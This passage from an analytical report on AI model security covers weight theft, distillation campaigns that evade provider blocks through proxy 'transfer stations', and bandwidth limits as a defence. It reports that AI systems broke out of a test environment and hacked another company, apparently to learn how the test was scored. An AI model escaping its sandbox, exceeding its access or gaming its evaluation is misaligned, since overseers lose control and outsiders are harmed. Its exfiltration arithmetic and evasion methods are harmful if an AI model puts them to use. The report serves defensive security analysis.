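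The State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His lawyers told the jury he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anyone.

Prosecutors said Ding copied the contents of internal documents into the Apple Notes app and turned them into PDF files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. He uploaded the files to his personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. He still worked at Google about 19 months after the copying began, which suggests that no one had noticed it for most of that time.

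The two-person rule in the 2024 guidance covers weights, so it would not have applied to these documents. Behavior analytics could have flagged regular uploads to a personal account, and stricter access by role might have reduced what Ding could read. A limit on outgoing data would have done nothing. At a generous 100 kilobytes per page, the whole haul was small:

2,000 pages × 100 kilobytes = 200 megabytes

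A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry that in 16 seconds.

### Copying through the interface

On 8 September 2026 NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It names six companies and describes what each allegedly did. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the allegations:

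| Company | Allegation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracted reasoning and reinforcement learning data, and attempted prompt injection against Claude Code |
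| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding capability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, but eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* lists what they count as abuse, including coordinated extraction, account misuse and efforts to get around providers' controls. The companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that strip out identifying data, and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, operators switched to another automatically.

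None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a common and neutral practice, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

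The ministry had used both arguments before. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The think tank CSET translated the ministry's reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, and noted in its introduction that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second argument bears on whether distillation is wrong, not on whether these companies did it.

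The allegations are specific and resemble earlier ones from American developers. According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks in February 2026. But the agencies may have relied on those companies' records, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation. The advisory describes the Chinese state as "likely" aware of the campaigns but does not allege that it directed them.

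None of this involved taking weights. The closest joint controls are the 2023 advice on protecting the query interface and the 2024 advice on monitoring for bulk collection. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows how far monitoring can go. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On average, that is:

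16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges per account

Spread over three months, this would be about seven a day, as few as in the earlier example with 50 accounts. The competitor already has many of the answers by the time a provider links such accounts, so monitoring limits this kind of copying more than it prevents it.

The September advisory also recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The earlier joint guidance does not recommend this. Altered answers could spoil a competitor's training data, but The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. A provider should therefore require strong evidence before altering answers, and blocking the account is fairer in doubtful cases.

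### Thefts that no one has reported

Two known intrusions show how close attackers can get to a developer's or model host's systems. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023, but the public did not learn of it until the newspaper's report.

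O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that in July 2026 OpenAI's AI systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the systems' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored, so this was not a known attempt to steal weights. The incident does show that the agencies' advice on isolation and on restricting outgoing connections matters for test environments as well as for storage.

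The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A company may not notice that someone has copied its weights, or may have commercial reasons to keep quiet if it does. An intelligence service that stole weights would have no reason to publish them. The LLaMA and miqu leaks are known because the people who leaked the weights posted them online.

Suppose that each theft has a one in five chance of becoming public. After three thefts, the chance that the public would know of none of them would be:

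0.8³ ≈ 51%

Reporting rules may not close this gap. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A theft that a competitor or government quietly exploited could fall outside that requirement.

### What frontier developers say they do

Developers publish some of their security measures, in varying detail. They revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

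| Document | Access to weights | Outgoing data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement of its ASL-3 protections (May 2025) | Two people must authorise it | Limits on bandwidth |
| OpenAI's post on securing research infrastructure (June 2024) | Several people must approve access to storage | Connections only to approved destinations |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Sets a RAND level for each type of dangerous capability | Covered by the RAND level |
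| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | A core research team, or a few experts for the most dangerous models | Protection against theft, with no method given |

**Anthropic** gives the most detail. It activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard when it released Claude Opus 4, and described more than 100 security controls. They include two-party authorisation for access to weights and a rule that only approved programs can run on staff computers. Two-party authorisation matches the joint guidance's two-person example, although it is unclear from the announcement whether the second person watches the session, as two-person control requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 lists *Deploying AI Systems Securely* and RAND's study among the guidance the company would align with where appropriate.

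Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Its scope excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders recruited by a state, so it would not cover the engineer in the earlier recruitment example, although two-party authorisation would still hinder the engineer.

OpenAI described measures similar to the controls in the joint guidance. Its requirement for approval by several people resembles the two-person rule, and its list of permitted destinations is the kind of firewall allow list that NSA and its partners recommend. OpenAI also uses private connections for the storage that holds research weights, which makes that storage less exposed to the internet.

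**Google DeepMind** uses RAND's scale in its framework, which recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyber attacks and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. This has an advantage over general promises because outsiders can look up what each level requires. But SL2 is meant to stop one capable professional, so it seems low for a model that a state might steal for its hacking ability.

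**Meta** makes the least specific commitment. For its most dangerous category, it promises protection only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. An auditor could not test this promise, for the same reason that one could not test the 2023 guidelines.

All four companies describe their own security. Customers can ask about a published commitment, but only an outside test can establish whether the controls work.

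### How a bandwidth limit buys time

Anthropic's limit on outgoing bandwidth goes beyond the joint guidance, which restricts where data may go but not how much may leave. It takes advantage of the size of the weights. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, copying one terabyte takes:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000 bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

The same file takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The table extends the calculation to lower limits and smaller files. The last column is for a model with 70 billion parameters at four bits each, roughly the form in which the Mistral model leaked.

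| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 500 gigabytes | 35 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 47 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 4.6 days | 8 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 3 days |

If the security team needs six hours to notice and stop a suspicious transfer, a thief with the fastest connection will already have finished. At 100 megabits per second, the thief will have 27% of the one-terabyte file, which is not enough to run the model. A speed limit is only useful if someone is monitoring transfers, since a patient thief could otherwise wait 22 hours or 93 days, depending on the limit, for the full file. The limit also has to apply to the total leaving the protected environment, or the thief could use ten connections at once.

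Even 100 megabits per second leaves room for many users of a text model. At 100 tokens per second and four bytes per token, one user's answer needs 3,200 bits per second:

100,000,000 ÷ 3,200 = 31,250 users at the same time

Real services need more than this, because each message carries extra data. A frontier developer has a harder problem than the contractor with 300 analysts, because it serves millions of people, sends new models to other data centres, and may produce images or video. Each of these activities needs either a higher limit or an exemption, and an attacker would look for the exemption. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected to lower them as it learned what normal work requires.

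### Whether deployers follow the 2024 controls

There appears to be no public survey or audit of how many organisations follow *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The organisations it is meant for, such as defence contractors and hospitals running licensed models, rarely publish their security arrangements, and the guidance contains no recommendation that they report anything.

The available evidence on whether deployers follow the guidance is indirect. Anthropic's policy names the document, and Sotiropoulos's guide to the UK code includes its advice on enclaves, so people who write security policies have read it. Neither source shows how many deployers keep their keys in an HSM or require two people to open the weights. An agency could find out by asking a sample of deployers who can read the weights, where the keys are, and whether anyone has tried to steal the weights in a test.
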